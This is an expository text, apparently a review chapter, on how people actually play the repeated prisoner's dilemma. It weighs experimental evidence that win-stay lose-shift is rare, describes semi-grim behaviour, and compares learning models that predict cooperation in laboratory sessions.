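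Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007), in *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, used Wedekind and Milinski's method for distinguishing the two strategies. In Lausanne, 48 students played one prisoner's dilemma of 12 rounds, without knowing when it would end. The payoffs were those of a donation game with a benefit of 400 and a cost of 100, a ratio at which WSLS does well in simulations. The researchers classed players who had made at least two choices after DC as Pavlovian if they cooperated in at most one third of those choices, and as tit-for-tat-like if they cooperated in at least two thirds. They found 15 Pavlovian players, 7 tit-for-tat-like players and 26 with no defined strategy.

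The Pavlovian and tit-for-tat-like groups earned more than the other players, but they may not have really used WSLS and tit-for-tat. When Kümmerli and colleagues combined these players with others who had played a related game, the two groups didn't differ significantly after CC, CD or DD. They should have differed sharply after DD, because WSLS players should cooperate then and tit-for-tat players should defect.

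### Estimating strategies and asking for them

Economists usually estimate strategies from all of a player's choices, as Kasberger and colleagues did for their human participants. They compare how well each strategy on a list explains the choices, allowing for occasional errors. Suppose a player cooperates three times after CC, defects once after CD and defects twice after DD. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger fit all six choices, while WSLS fits only four. If players depart from their strategy in 5 percent of choices, each mismatch makes the choices 19 times less likely, so this player's choices are 361 times as likely under tit-for-tat as under WSLS.

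This method can't tell whether the woman was using tit-for-tat or grim trigger, because she never defected on a cooperator. Its results also depend on which strategies the researcher lists. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022) point out in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that if the list contains only always defect and tit-for-tat, the method will assign everyone to one or the other, even if nobody uses either.

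Researchers can instead use the strategy method, in which players choose a strategy from a menu or state how they would respond to each outcome, and a computer then plays for them. This reveals responses to outcomes that might never occur in ordinary play. But a menu may leave out a strategy that people would have liked, and players may prefer simple strategies because their payoffs are easier to work out. The incentives also change. A strategy may play against those of 20 other people, so a single choice determines hundreds of moves and luck tends to even out. Backhaus and Breitmoser say nobody can yet measure how much this makes stated strategies differ from those people use when choosing move by move.

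The two methods have different weaknesses, but studies using either have found little WSLS. In their 2018 survey, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette concluded that studies assuming deterministic strategies consistently find that always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger account for most behaviour. When conditions are less favourable to cooperation, some players also use a version of tit-for-tat that starts with a defection. In a 2019 study, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked participants for their strategies and found little need for strategies that depend on more than the previous round. In the human games that Kasberger and colleagues analysed, WSLS accounted for at most 5 percent of players.

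Games with mistakes provide a better test, because they show how cooperators respond to a defection. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber ran an experiment in which some moves were switched to the opposite of what the player intended. Players knew how often this happened, but not whether a given defection by the other player was deliberate. The researchers compared 20 strategies. According to Rossetti and Hilbe, there was little sign of WSLS even where theory strongly favours it.

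Players in that experiment said they tended to give the other person the benefit of the doubt, treating a first defection as an error and defecting only after several. Leniency and WSLS both deal with mistakes, but a lenient player keeps cooperating after one, so the pair avoids the round of mutual defection that two WSLS players go through before they cooperate again.

### A test on 167,468 choices

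Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, combined data on 2,612 participants from 161 laboratory sessions. Partners saw each other's moves accurately, and each game had a fixed chance of continuing after every round. The next table shows how often people cooperated after each outcome, listing their own move first.

| Last round | Number of choices | People who cooperated next | WSLS | Tit-for-tat |
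|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 59,436 | 96.6% | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| CD | 16,704 | 30.6% | Defect | Defect |
| DC | 16,704 | 33.2% | Defect | Cooperate |
| DD | 74,624 | 5.2% | Cooperate | Defect |

WSLS correctly predicts 96.6 percent of choices after CC, 69.4 percent after CD and 66.8 percent after DC, but only 5.2 percent after DD. Weighting these figures by the number of choices gives about 84,000 correct predictions out of 167,468, or 50 percent. Tossing a coin would do as well. The same calculation for other rules gives:

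| Rule | All later rounds | After CD or DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS (1, 0, 0, 1) | 50% | 68% | 5% |
| Tit-for-tat (1, 0, 1, 0) | 87% | 51% | 95% |
| Grim trigger (1, 0, 0, 0) | 90% | 68% | 95% |
| Repeat your own last move (1, 1, 0, 0) | 86% | 49% | 95% |
| Always defect (0, 0, 0, 0) | 57% | 68% | 95% |

No deterministic memory-one strategy can fit these choices better than grim trigger, because grim trigger matches the majority after every outcome. It fits 90 percent of them, but a strategy that ignores the other player and always repeats its own last move would fit 86 percent, since four fifths of the choices came after CC or DD, when people almost always repeated their last move.

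WSLS's failure to describe how people play is due entirely to what they do after mutual defection. After one-sided defections, it describes their play better than tit-for-tat and as well as grim trigger.

People gave up defection in 33 percent of cases after earning T, the highest payoff, but in only 5 percent after earning P, the payoff for mutual defection. No fixed aspiration level produces this pattern, because a player satisfied with P would also be satisfied with T and so should be at least as likely to repeat a defection that earned T. Grim trigger's high score might suggest that people repeat what satisfies them and are easily satisfied, since a player who counts mutual defection as a win plays (1, 0, 0, 0), but the pattern rules out this explanation too. People seem to respond not only to their own payoff but also to what happened to the other player, or to what they expect the other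 player to do next.

### What the averages hide

The table counts choices, not people, and people who keep defecting make far more choices after DD than WSLS players do. Suppose ten WSLS players pair up and each pair plays one ten-round game, and ten constant defectors do the same. In each WSLS pair, one player defects by mistake early on, both defect in the next round, and both then return to cooperation. Each WSLS player therefore chooses once after DD, while each defector does so nine times. Only 10 of the 100 choices after DD are cooperative, although half the players use WSLS. The 5.2 percent in the real data is therefore not the share of people who use WSLS.

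The averages also combine different kinds of games. In 48 of the 161 sessions, either no equilibrium supported cooperation, or always defecting earned more on average than grim trigger against an opponent equally likely to use either. People in those sessions would have had good reason to stay in mutual defection. However, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found that game conditions mainly affected people's first moves. After that, people responded to each outcome in roughly the same way across games.

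Backhaus and Breitmoser (2018), in *God Does Not Play Dice, but Do We?*, report results separately for 12 experiments, including Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009). The table shows the percentage of players who cooperated after each outcome in the second half of each session, when they had some experience.

| Experiment | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011 | 97.9 | 37.6 | 36.2 | 4.1 |
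| Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2015 | 97.6 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 3.5 |
| Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012 | 97.1 | 48.7 | 41.2 | 8.3 |
| Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009 | 95.8 | 39.8 | 51.7 | 37.5 |
| All 12 experiments | 97.1 | 32.7 | 37.6 | 3.9 |

Players in Aoyagi and Fréchette's experiment cooperated unusually often after mutual defection, but only nine of them made at least five choices after that outcome. In each of the other 11 experiments, the rate of cooperation after mutual defection was below 12 percent in both halves of the sessions.

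Players did not move closer to WSLS with experience. Between the first and second halves, cooperation after DD fell from 6.5 to 3.9 percent, whereas WSLS requires 100 percent. Cooperation after DC rose from 32.2 to 37.6 percent, whereas WSLS requires zero.

### Semi-grim players

The cooperation rates after CD and DC are close to one third in most experiments. Yves Breitmoser drew attention to this pattern in 2015 and called it semi-grim. In his account, a semi-grim player cooperates with a probability of roughly 0.9 after CC, 0.3 when only one player defected (CD or DC), and 0.1 after DD.

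An average of 0.3 could mean that everyone cooperates three times in ten or that three people in ten always cooperate. The response to CD helps separate these explanations, since nearly all the usual deterministic strategies require a player to defect after being exploited. Backhaus and Breitmoser tested whether the choices of each player who had made at least five after CD differed significantly from an even split between cooperation and defection. In the second halves of sessions, the choices of only 141 of 448 players (31 percent) did.

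That result is hard to explain if most people follow a fixed rule with rare errors. With exactly five choices, the test detects a player only if all five are the same. Someone whose rule is to always defect, but who errs once in 20 choices, would defect all five times 77 percent of the time. Someone who cooperates at random three times in ten would make five identical choices only 17 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because many players made more than five choices, but 31 percent is much closer to the 17 percent expected from random choice.

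Players might also be using deterministic rules with longer memories. Tit-for-two-tats players, for example, cooperate after a first defection and defect after a second, which looks random if you consider only the last round. Backhaus and Breitmoser therefore fitted mixtures of ten deterministic strategies to each treatment, five with a one-round memory and five with a two-round memory, including a version of WSLS in each group. The best mixtures predicted cooperation after CD in only 21 percent of choices, while the actual rate was 33 percent.

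In their later analysis of the same 145,000 choices, Backhaus and Breitmoser compared semi-grim players with the best of 1,046 combinations of deterministic strategies. They chose that combination after seeing the data, deliberately giving the deterministic strategies an advantage. A simple population of defectors and two kinds of semi-grim player, strong and cautious cooperators, still fitted significantly better. Strong cooperators usually cooperate in the first round and cautious cooperators do so less often, but both respond to later outcomes in the same way. As δ rises, the share of defectors falls and strong cooperators begin to outnumber cautious ones.

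It is less clear why people would behave like this. In some equilibria of repeated games, each player randomises so that the other gains nothing by choosing one move over the other. Backhaus and Breitmoser first took their results as support for that theory, but in the later analysis they concluded that responses to expected payoffs can't explain the observed probabilities. They suggest, more simply, that people know what to expect after CC or DD but are unsure after a one-sided defection. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also doubt that players consciously randomise.

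For WSLS, it hardly matters whether individuals randomise or follow different fixed rules. In both cases, most people who reach mutual defection stay there.

### Why the early and later studies disagree

Players' responses after DC, which the early researchers used to classify them, were surprisingly similar in the early and later studies. Wedekind and Milinski found that about twice as many students defected again after DC as returned to cooperation. In the data from 161 sessions, people defected again in 67 percent of cases and cooperated in 33 percent, also a ratio of two to one.

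The disagreement comes mainly from classifying players as Pavlovian if they defect again after DC. Always defect and grim trigger also defect after DC, and later studies find that both strategies are common. WSLS differs from grim trigger only by cooperating after DD, and Kümmerli and colleagues found no significant difference in cooperation after DD between their Pavlovian and tit-for-tat-like players.

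Classifying people from only a few choices can also produce types that don't exist. Suppose everyone cooperates after DC with probability 1/3, and a researcher sees two such choices from each person. By chance, 4/9 of the players will defect both times and count as Pavlovian, 1/9 will cooperate both times and count as tit-for-tat-like, and the other 4/9 will fit neither type. The researcher will count four times as many "Pavlovian" as "tit-for-tat-like" players, although everyone has the same probability of cooperating. Backhaus and Breitmoser demonstrated the problem by simulating 100 people who each tossed a fair coin four times. A standard method for grouping similar individuals always found at least three kinds of people, including one that tossed about 15 percent heads and another that tossed about 85 percent.

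Classification may not explain everything, and the conditions of the early experiments might also have contributed. If the Bern students returned to cooperation after DD, as Frozen Evolution implies, they behaved differently from almost every later group. Rossetti and Hilbe note that players in the 1998 experiment weren't anonymous and that everyone in the laboratory could see their decisions. Being watched may make players more willing to return to cooperation. In 2005, Dal Bó criticised earlier research more generally for practices such as having people play against computers, whose programmed replies determine which outcomes a player responds to. Most later experiments also let people play many supergames with new partners, while Kümmerli and colleagues' students played only one.

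The later evidence deserves more weight because it comes from thousands of people in many laboratories and includes their choices after mutual defection. But a small minority could easily use WSLS without being detected, especially in games without mistakes, where successful cooperators rarely reach mutual defection.

### From winning simulations to human behaviour

The argument that people should use WSLS because it wins evolutionary simulations has four premises:

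1. WSLS wins under a wide range of conditions.
2. People play under similar conditions.
3. Evolution or learning has led people to the strategies that win under those conditions.
4. People can use the rule, and their partners can make sense of it.

WSLS wins many simulations, but under a narrower range of conditions than the premise needs. In Imhof and colleagues' calculations, it won only if the benefit of cooperating was at least two or three times the cost. In Baek and colleagues' larger set of strategies, the population used it only about a quarter of the time, even when the benefit was five times the cost. Rossetti and Hilbe add that many modellers assume mutations are rare because this makes the calculations faster. When mutations are rare, nearly everyone uses the same strategy, which helps strategies like WSLS that do well against themselves. If mutations are so frequent that all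 strategies are about equally common, selection favours whichever strategy would win a tournament against all the others.

Human populations seem to be varied, since people in experiments differ a good deal in how they play. WSLS does poorly when many others defect, because its users keep returning to cooperation. Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that tit-for-tat may have an advantage in varied populations because it is harder to exploit.

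People also usually interact with others between meetings with the same partner, so they must remember how things stood. Participants who only read about what imaginary partners had done remembered it badly, and their errors increased with the number of other partners in between. Simulations with error rates that high favoured always defect and grim trigger. People who had played against their partners remembered much better and could still tell cooperators from defectors a week later. They retained an impression of the other person, but a WSLS player needs to remember whether both players made the same move last time.

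The premise that evolution or learning has already brought people to the winning strategy has the least support. Evolutionary models show which strategies would do well in a given environment, but Rossetti and Hilbe stress that they leave out the emotions and values that guide people's decisions. The models have predicted fairly well that people cooperate more when games are likely to last longer and when mutual cooperation has a higher payoff. But many strategies would produce these effects, so they aren't evidence for WSLS in particular. Within a session, players moved slightly away from WSLS as they gained experience.

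People could follow the rule if someone explained it to them, but its logic is not obvious. Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that it may seem odd to return to cooperation only after both players have defected. In the game between two WSLS players where Ann slipped, a partner who didn't know her strategy would probably have thought her second defection was deliberate, and might not have cooperated in the next round.

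"Should" can also mean that people would earn more by using WSLS, whatever they do now. This depends on their partners. Suppose a partner responds to each outcome with exactly the average frequencies from the 161 sessions, and the game is very long. With Axelrod's payoffs, four strategies would earn the following averages per round:

| Strategy | Average payoff against the average partner |
|---|---|
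| Always cooperate | 2.72 |
| WSLS | 1.99 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.88 |
| Always defect | 1.28 |

WSLS does slightly better than tit-for-tat because it switches to cooperation after mutual defection. A player who cooperates alone at that point earns nothing in that round but raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round from 5 to 33 percent. Unconditional cooperation does better still, because the average partner nearly always continues mutual cooperation and often goes back to cooperating after exploiting someone.

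But partners differ, and some always defect. Against them, an unconditional cooperator earns 0 a round, WSLS earns 0.5 and always defecting earns 1. Laboratory games are also short, with an average of 6.7 rounds in the median session, so there is little time to make up the payoff lost by cooperating alone. Someone stuck in mutual defection would therefore need to judge whether the other player will always defect or is only waiting for a sign of cooperation, which WSLS players don't do.

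## How well learning models predict play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Researchers can judge a learning model by how well it fits the choices used to set its parameters, or by how well it predicts choices in other sessions. Prediction is the harder test, because a model with many parameters can fit chance patterns in the original data that won't recur. Predicting a player's next move from their last one is much easier than predicting a whole session from the payoffs and the probability of another round.

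### Learning about moves or strategies

In the 1960s, Rapoport and Chammah had pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma 300 times, with payoffs of 10, 1, −1 and −10. Players cooperated about 30 percent of the time in rounds 51 to 100 and more than half the time in the last 50 rounds. Erev and Roth (2007) point out in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* that simple learning models predict the opposite trend. Defecting earns 9 more than cooperating in this game whatever the other player does, so a player who learns only about the two moves should gradually stop cooperating.

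They also describe a thesis in which Danieli repeated the experiment. Pairs who stayed together cooperated in 65 percent of moves in the last 50 rounds. When players in groups of four changed partners after every round, cooperation fell to 15 percent, much closer to what the simple models predict.

Learning models can predict play very well where reciprocity doesn't matter. In ten randomly chosen games in which one player's gain was the other's loss, a model whose two parameters came from an earlier study of individual decisions predicted behaviour more accurately than the average of 16 observed pairs would have. The equilibrium prediction was only about as accurate as a prediction based on one observed pair.

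To explain cooperation between lasting partners, Erev and Roth (2001) let the players in their model learn about tit-for-tat as well as the two moves, cooperate and defect. Hanaki, Sethi and colleagues agree in *Learning Strategies* (2002) that adding tit-for-tat significantly improved the model's predictions, but they object that the choice of that strategy was arbitrary.

They instead gave simulated players all 26 strategies that an automaton with one or two states can carry out. A player keeps a strategy for a number of rounds and then updates its score, or attraction:

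new attraction = (1 − ω) × old attraction + ω × average payoff while using the strategy.

The weight ω was 0.1 in the main simulations. Players usually chose strategies with high attractions, and they were about seven times as likely to choose a strategy as one whose attraction was half a point lower.

The model also needs starting attractions, because people enter a laboratory with prior experience. Hanaki and colleagues let 1,000 simulated players learn for a long time, with occasional changes of partner, until the popularity of each strategy stabilized. The players then used the attractions they had learned to start a 50-round game with a single partner. The researchers compared the results with those of an experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey, in which 24 pairs of people played under the same conditions.

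With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 9, 8, 2 and 1, four strategies became common, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The most common was win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), which Hanaki and colleagues call "punish until the opponent retaliates". These payoffs suit WSLS well because two rounds of mutual cooperation yield 16 (2R), while defecting against a cooperator and then both defecting yields only 11 (T + P).

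Most simulated pairs cooperated steadily, as did more than half of the human pairs. This agreement is not evidence that people were using WSLS, because any two of the four common strategies cooperate with each other in every round.

Learning about strategies made a clearer difference in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to coordinate but disagree about how. One gets 18 and the other 6 if they coordinate, and both get 3 if they don't. Most human pairs took turns getting the better payoff. Most simulated players who learned about strategies also took turns, but those who learned only about moves didn't.

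In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, Hanaki and colleagues' version of learning about moves could also produce cooperation. Both moves started with an attraction of 5. If both players cooperated in the first round, the payoff of 8 raised the attraction of cooperating to 6.5, and each player was 99.8 percent likely to cooperate again. If both defected, the payoff of 2 lowered the attraction of defecting to 3.5, and each player was 99.8 percent likely to switch to cooperation. The starting attraction worked like an aspiration level between these two payoffs, so the players began much as win-stay, lose-shift players would.

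Hanaki and colleagues tried 324 combinations of parameter values and kept the one that worked best across four games. They compared only broad patterns and left prediction of new data to later work.

Ioannou and Romero (2014), in *Learning with repeated-game strategies*, study simulated players who also give credit to strategies they didn't use. This is difficult in a repeated game because the payoff from always defecting, for example, depends on how the partner would have responded. The players look for strategies consistent with the partner's recent moves and use those to calculate what their own unused strategies would have earned.

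One study added strategies to three existing models of learning about moves and tested them on human play in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt and Chicken. (In Stag Hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players.) All three models fitted substantially better when players could learn about strategies. The self-tuning version of Camerer and Ho's model fitted best.

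In long simulations of Ioannou and Romero's model, grim trigger was the most common strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, while WSLS and grim trigger were the most common in Stag Hunt and Chicken. Their payoffs and learning rule both differed from those of Hanaki and colleagues, and either difference could explain why grim trigger replaced WSLS as the most common strategy in the prisoner's dilemma. Only about a fifth of the prisoner's dilemma pairs settled down within 3,000 rounds, and some took more than 30,000, so laboratory subjects would be far from the end of this process.

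### A model of how people open

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used their data from 161 sessions to try to predict cooperation in whole sessions. In their model, which has only six parameters, players learn whether to cooperate in the first round of a supergame. In later rounds, they respond to the previous round with fixed probabilities that are the same for all players and games.

The model measures payoffs on a scale where mutual defection pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays 1. On this scale, g is the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator, and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Axelrod's payoffs give g = 1 and l = 0.5. The researchers combine these numbers with the chance of another round, δ:

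Δ = δ − (g + l)/(1 + g + l).

The fraction is the value of δ at which grim trigger and always defect earn the same against an opponent who is equally likely to use either. With Axelrod's payoffs it is 0.6, so Δ is 0.15 when δ is 0.75. A positive Δ means that cooperating is a reasonable risk for someone who doesn't know what the other player will do.

The first equation gives the probability that a player opens a supergame with cooperation:

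p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β·Δ + E))).

E stands for the player's experience and starts at zero. The second equation updates it after every supergame:

new E = old E + λ·a·V.

Here V is the player's total payoff from the supergame, and a is 1 if the player opened with cooperation and −1 if with defection. The player becomes more likely to open the same way again if the total is positive and less likely if it is negative.

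The average estimates were α = −0.268, β = 1.291 and λ = 0.182. Suppose g and l are both 2 and δ is 0.8, so that Δ is zero and a supergame lasts five rounds on average. A new player cooperates in the first round 43.3 percent of the time. The table shows how one five-round supergame changes that probability. The first two rows are Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's examples, and the others follow from the same equations.

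| What happened in the supergame | Total payoff | Chance of opening with cooperation next time |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated throughout | 5 | 65.6% |
| The player defected on a cooperator, then both defected | 3 | 30.6% |
| The player cooperated with a defector, then both defected | −2 | 34.7% |
| Both defected throughout | 0 | 43.3% |

After a one-sided defection, both players become less willing to open with cooperation, because the defector gained from defecting and the cooperator lost from cooperating. A supergame of constant defection changes nothing, because its payoff of 0 counts as neither a win nor a loss. A Bush-Mosteller learner with an aspiration level between P and R would become more cooperative after such a supergame. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also tried estimating from the data the level above which a payoff counts as a success, but the predictions became slightly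 worse.

Because players respond to total payoffs, a long supergame affects their later behavior more than a short one. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation would raise the probability of cooperation from 43 to about 82 percent, instead of 66 percent. A version of the model that used average payoffs did worse. This fits an earlier experimental finding that people cooperate more after supergames that last longer than expected.

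The remaining three parameters define a semi-grim strategy. They are the probabilities of cooperating after the first round: 0.995 after mutual cooperation, 0.355 after a one-sided defection and 0.012 after mutual defection. A pair that opens with mutual cooperation will probably continue it, and a pair that opens with mutual defection will probably stay there. If only one player cooperates, both cooperate in the next round with probability 0.355², or 13 percent, and both defect with probability 0.645², or 42 percent. Otherwise, only one cooperates again. Such pairs reach mutual defection before mutual cooperation about 77 percent of the time.

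### Predicting sessions the model has not seen

The researchers tested the model by dividing the sessions into ten groups and predicting each group with parameters estimated from the other nine. For each predicted group, they gave the model the payoffs, δ, and the number and lengths of the supergames, but nothing about what the participants in that group did. Simulated players generated their own experience as they played.

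They compared the model with a regression that used only Δ and with several machine-learning methods. The table gives typical errors (the square root of the mean squared error) in percentage points. The first row of predictions uses the same cooperation rate everywhere.

| Prediction method | Average cooperation in a session | Cooperation round by round | Average in unfamiliar treatments | Average in the second half of a session |
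|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 22.7 | 27.8 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Regression on Δ | 13.7 | 19.9 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12.0 | 17.8 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| First-move learning model | 11.7 | 17.6 | 13.3 | 14.8 |

For ordinary new sessions, the learning model did significantly better than the regression but not significantly better than the best machine-learning method. An error of 12 points is still large, because if the model predicts 50 percent cooperation, the actual rate could easily be 40 or 60 percent.

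The third column is a better test of whether the model generalises. The researchers split the sessions into five groups according to how favourable the game was to cooperation, and predicted each group from the other four. For example, they predicted play in games where no equilibrium supports cooperation using only games where one does. All the methods made larger errors, but the learning model lost the least accuracy. For the last column, they estimated the models from the first halves of some sessions and predicted the second halves of others. In both tests, the learning model's advantage over the best machine-learning method just missed statistical significance.

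More complicated versions predicted hardly any better. In one with 11 parameters, players learned both how to open and how to respond after each outcome, and the model's typical error for average cooperation was 11.8 points. A version with two types of player reduced the error from 11.75 to 11.66 points, which wasn't a significant improvement.

Models in which people learn to choose among deterministic strategies did significantly worse. When players learned by reinforcement to choose among always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, with occasional mistakes, the error was 13.2 points. This is consistent with the earlier finding that models need repeated-game strategies, because players in Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model in effect learn to choose between two such strategies, which open differently and then respond in the same semi-grim way. The model credits the opening move with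 everything the player earns in the supergame, including the results of the partner's later cooperation or retaliation.

### Experience changes openings more than responses

The raw data also suggest that learning mainly affects how people play the first round of each game. As the session went on, people cooperated in the first round more often when Δ was above 0.15 and less often when it was negative. Between those values, the rate stayed near 50 percent. Responses after the first round hardly changed with experience.

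The payoffs explain these trends. In all but one of the sessions with a negative Δ, people who opened with defection earned more on average than people who opened with cooperation. When Δ was only slightly positive, people earned about the same with either opening, so experience didn't consistently lead them toward cooperation or defection.

According to the model, differences in experience account for about 88 percent of the variation between treatments in how often people cooperate at the start of the last supergame. The direct effect of Δ accounts for the rest. The payoffs and the chance of another round determine what people experience, so most of their influence on the last supergame comes through earlier results.

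Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder suggest that people learn little about how to respond after the first round because learning takes effort, so they concentrate on the decision where it raises their payoff most. They calculated what a player could earn if everyone else behaved as the model predicts. The best fixed strategy earned 43.6 per session on their normalised scale. Learning how to open raised this to 54.3, and learning how to respond to every outcome raised it only to 55.4. The calculation supports their suggestion but doesn't test it, because nobody measured the effort.

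The same learning rule can also make people with identical initial tendencies behave very differently. In the example with Δ = 0, someone who cooperates throughout two five-round supergames becomes 82 percent likely to open with cooperation, compared with 20 percent for someone who twice exploits a cooperator and then settles into mutual defection. An observer might think the first person was cooperative by nature and the second selfish.

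Whole groups can diverge in the same way. The researchers simulated groups of 14 for 10,000 supergames, with Δ = 0.11 and δ = 0.5. The middle 90 percent of groups ended with cooperation rates from 0 to 79 percent. With 1,000 players per group, the range was still 24 to 60 percent, but it shrank to 44 to 49 percent when every supergame was also fixed at its expected length. An experimenter who runs only one or two sessions under these conditions could easily mistake chance variation for an effect of the treatment.

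The model predicts that two games with the same Δ can produce different amounts of cooperation. If g rises and l falls by the same amount, cooperation should fall when Δ is high and rise when Δ is low. Existing experiments can't test this prediction.

### Predicting the next move

Nay and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Predicting Human Cooperation*, used two regression equations to analyze 168,386 decisions from 30 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some versions had mistakes, random payoffs or a known last round. The first equation predicts the first move from the rules and payoffs. The second predicts later moves from the same information plus the round number and both players' previous moves. Neither equation accounts for what players learned in earlier supergames.

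The researchers predicted play in each version of the game using equations estimated from the other 29. They correctly predicted 68 percent of first moves and 86 percent of later ones. A self-tuning version of Camerer and Ho's model that learned only about moves correctly predicted 48 percent of first moves and 62 percent of later ones, no better than a simple baseline.

The 86 percent is less impressive than it sounds. A player's own last move was the strongest predictor, and in Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's data, assuming that people repeat their last move is also right 86 percent of the time. The two datasets overlap, so the matching figures aren't independent confirmation, but they show how easy the next move is to predict once play has settled down.

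When the model predicted a whole game without seeing any of its moves, its typical error for average cooperation was 12.6 percentage points. A version that ignored the history and used the first-move equation for every round had an error of 11.3 points, which wasn't significantly different. Knowing how people respond to the last move helped much more with predicting individuals than with predicting averages.

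Nay and Vorobeychik also used their equations to simulate games in which everyone makes the same opening move. In an average game, the cooperation rate in later rounds was 18 percent if everyone opened with defection and 68 percent if everyone opened with cooperation. In the game most favourable to cooperation, the rate was still 43 percent when everyone opened with defection. In the least favourable game, it was only 35 percent when everyone opened with cooperation.

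These simulations may exaggerate the effect of getting people to cooperate in the first round. In the experiments, people chose their own first moves, and those who started by cooperating may have been more inclined to cooperate in every round. Part of that difference would then appear in the equations as an effect of the previous move.

### An aspiration level between P and R

Guilfoos and Pape (2016), in *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory*, estimate that people aspire to a payoff above that of mutual defection (P) and below that of mutual cooperation (R). A WSLS player with that aspiration level would treat mutual defection as a loss and always cooperate in the next round, but people in the pooled data cooperated after mutual defection only about 5 percent of the time.

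Gilboa and Schmeidler's case-based decision theory (1995) offers a possible answer. Players remember past situations, what they did and what they earned. They score each action by adding up how far its past payoffs were above or below the aspiration level, giving more weight to situations that resemble the present one. They favour the action with the higher score.

Suppose a player with Axelrod's payoffs has an aspiration level of 2 and treats all past situations as equally similar. The player remembers cooperating once with a defector, which earned 0, or 2 less than the aspiration level, so cooperation has a score of −2. Mutual defection earns 1, so each round of it lowers the score of defecting by 1. After one round, defecting has a score of −1 and still looks better. Cooperation becomes more attractive only after the third round, when the score of defecting falls to −3. A player who remembers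 ten such attempts to cooperate would need 21 rounds of mutual defection before cooperation looked better.

This player is disappointed by every mutual defection but usually defects again because cooperation has given lower payoffs. A WSLS player doesn't make this comparison, since it considers only the last payoff. A player can therefore have an aspiration level between P and R and still rarely cooperate after mutual defection, so such an aspiration level isn't enough to produce WSLS.

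Guilfoos and Pape fitted their model to an experiment by Camera and Casari in which people in small groups repeatedly changed partners. The model matched the changes in cooperation over time better than an existing statistical model. They also predict that cooperation would begin to rise if such games lasted longer, particularly when players can see past moves but not who made them. The estimated aspiration level depends on the model being right, since nobody asked participants what payoff would satisfy them. In *Estimating Case-Based Learning* (Guilfoos and Pape, 2020), they found that case-based learning also fitted choices in another set of games, and predicted choices left out of the estimation, better than reinforcement learning and self-tuning attraction learning did.

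### When different rules fit the same choices

When one rule fits the data well, another may fit just as well. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalyzed the data from Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's experiment with mistakes. They added a strategy called Payback, which is similar to tit-for-tat but can be part of an equilibrium. Most of the support that the original analysis had given to tit-for-tat then shifted to Payback.

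Parameters can also compensate for one another within a single model. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Implementation of the Experience-Weighted Attraction Model* explains that researchers use estimates from Camerer and Ho's model to calculate a player's prediction errors in each round and look for matching brain signals. Such work depends on separating the parameters correctly.

If attractions are weighted averages of past credits, then after a long spell of mutual cooperation with Axelrod's payoffs, the attraction of cooperating is about 3 and that of defecting is about 5δ, where δ is now the weight on missed payoffs. The chance of cooperating depends on the difference between the two, multiplied by the player's sensitivity to attractions. A player with a weight of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 1 cooperates 88 percent of the time, as does one with a weight of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 4. Observing more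 rounds of mutual cooperation would not distinguish them, but after a long spell of mutual defection, the first would defect 73 percent of the time and the second 98 percent.

Varying the games helps for the same reason. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's model, α = −0.268 and β = 1.291 imply that 46.5 percent of new players open with cooperation when Δ is 0.1. Setting β to zero and α to −0.139 gives the same prediction, so an experimenter who studied only that game couldn't tell whether Δ mattered. Adding a game with Δ = 0.3 would help distinguish the two pairs of values, because the first predicts 53 percent there and the second still predicts 46.5.

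Researchers can use parameter recovery to check in advance whether their data are good enough to estimate a model's parameters. They choose parameter values, simulate participants who follow the model exactly, and estimate the parameters from the simulated choices. If the estimates are far from the chosen values, estimates from real people can't be trusted either. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder ran such a check and concluded that their method should work on a data set as large as theirs. Successful recovery shows that the method can find the right parameters if people follow the model, but not that they do follow it. To test whether they can tell two rival models apart, researchers would also need to simulate players who follow each one and check that the correct model fits better.

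Another check is to simulate a fitted model and look for patterns that the researchers didn't use to fit it. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder chose their parameters to match average cooperation, not how much cooperation varied between sessions. In sessions with Δ between 0 and 0.15, the middle 90 percent of actual cooperation rates ran from 15 to 70 percent, and the middle 90 percent of simulated rates ran from 21 to 65 percent. The model reproduced most of the spread with players who all used the same rule. This result applies to games in which people saw each other's moves accurately. In games with mistakes, people seem to take more past rounds into account, and there aren't yet enough experiments to repeat the analysis.

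## Whether people learn from their own payoffs or copy those who do better

People who cooperate less as an experiment goes on may have been reacting to their own poor results, or they may have noticed that defectors earn more. Two-player games seldom separate these explanations. With Axelrod's payoffs, for example, someone who cooperates with a defector earns 0 while the partner earns 5. That player will defect next whether they drop moves that earned little or copy whoever did better.

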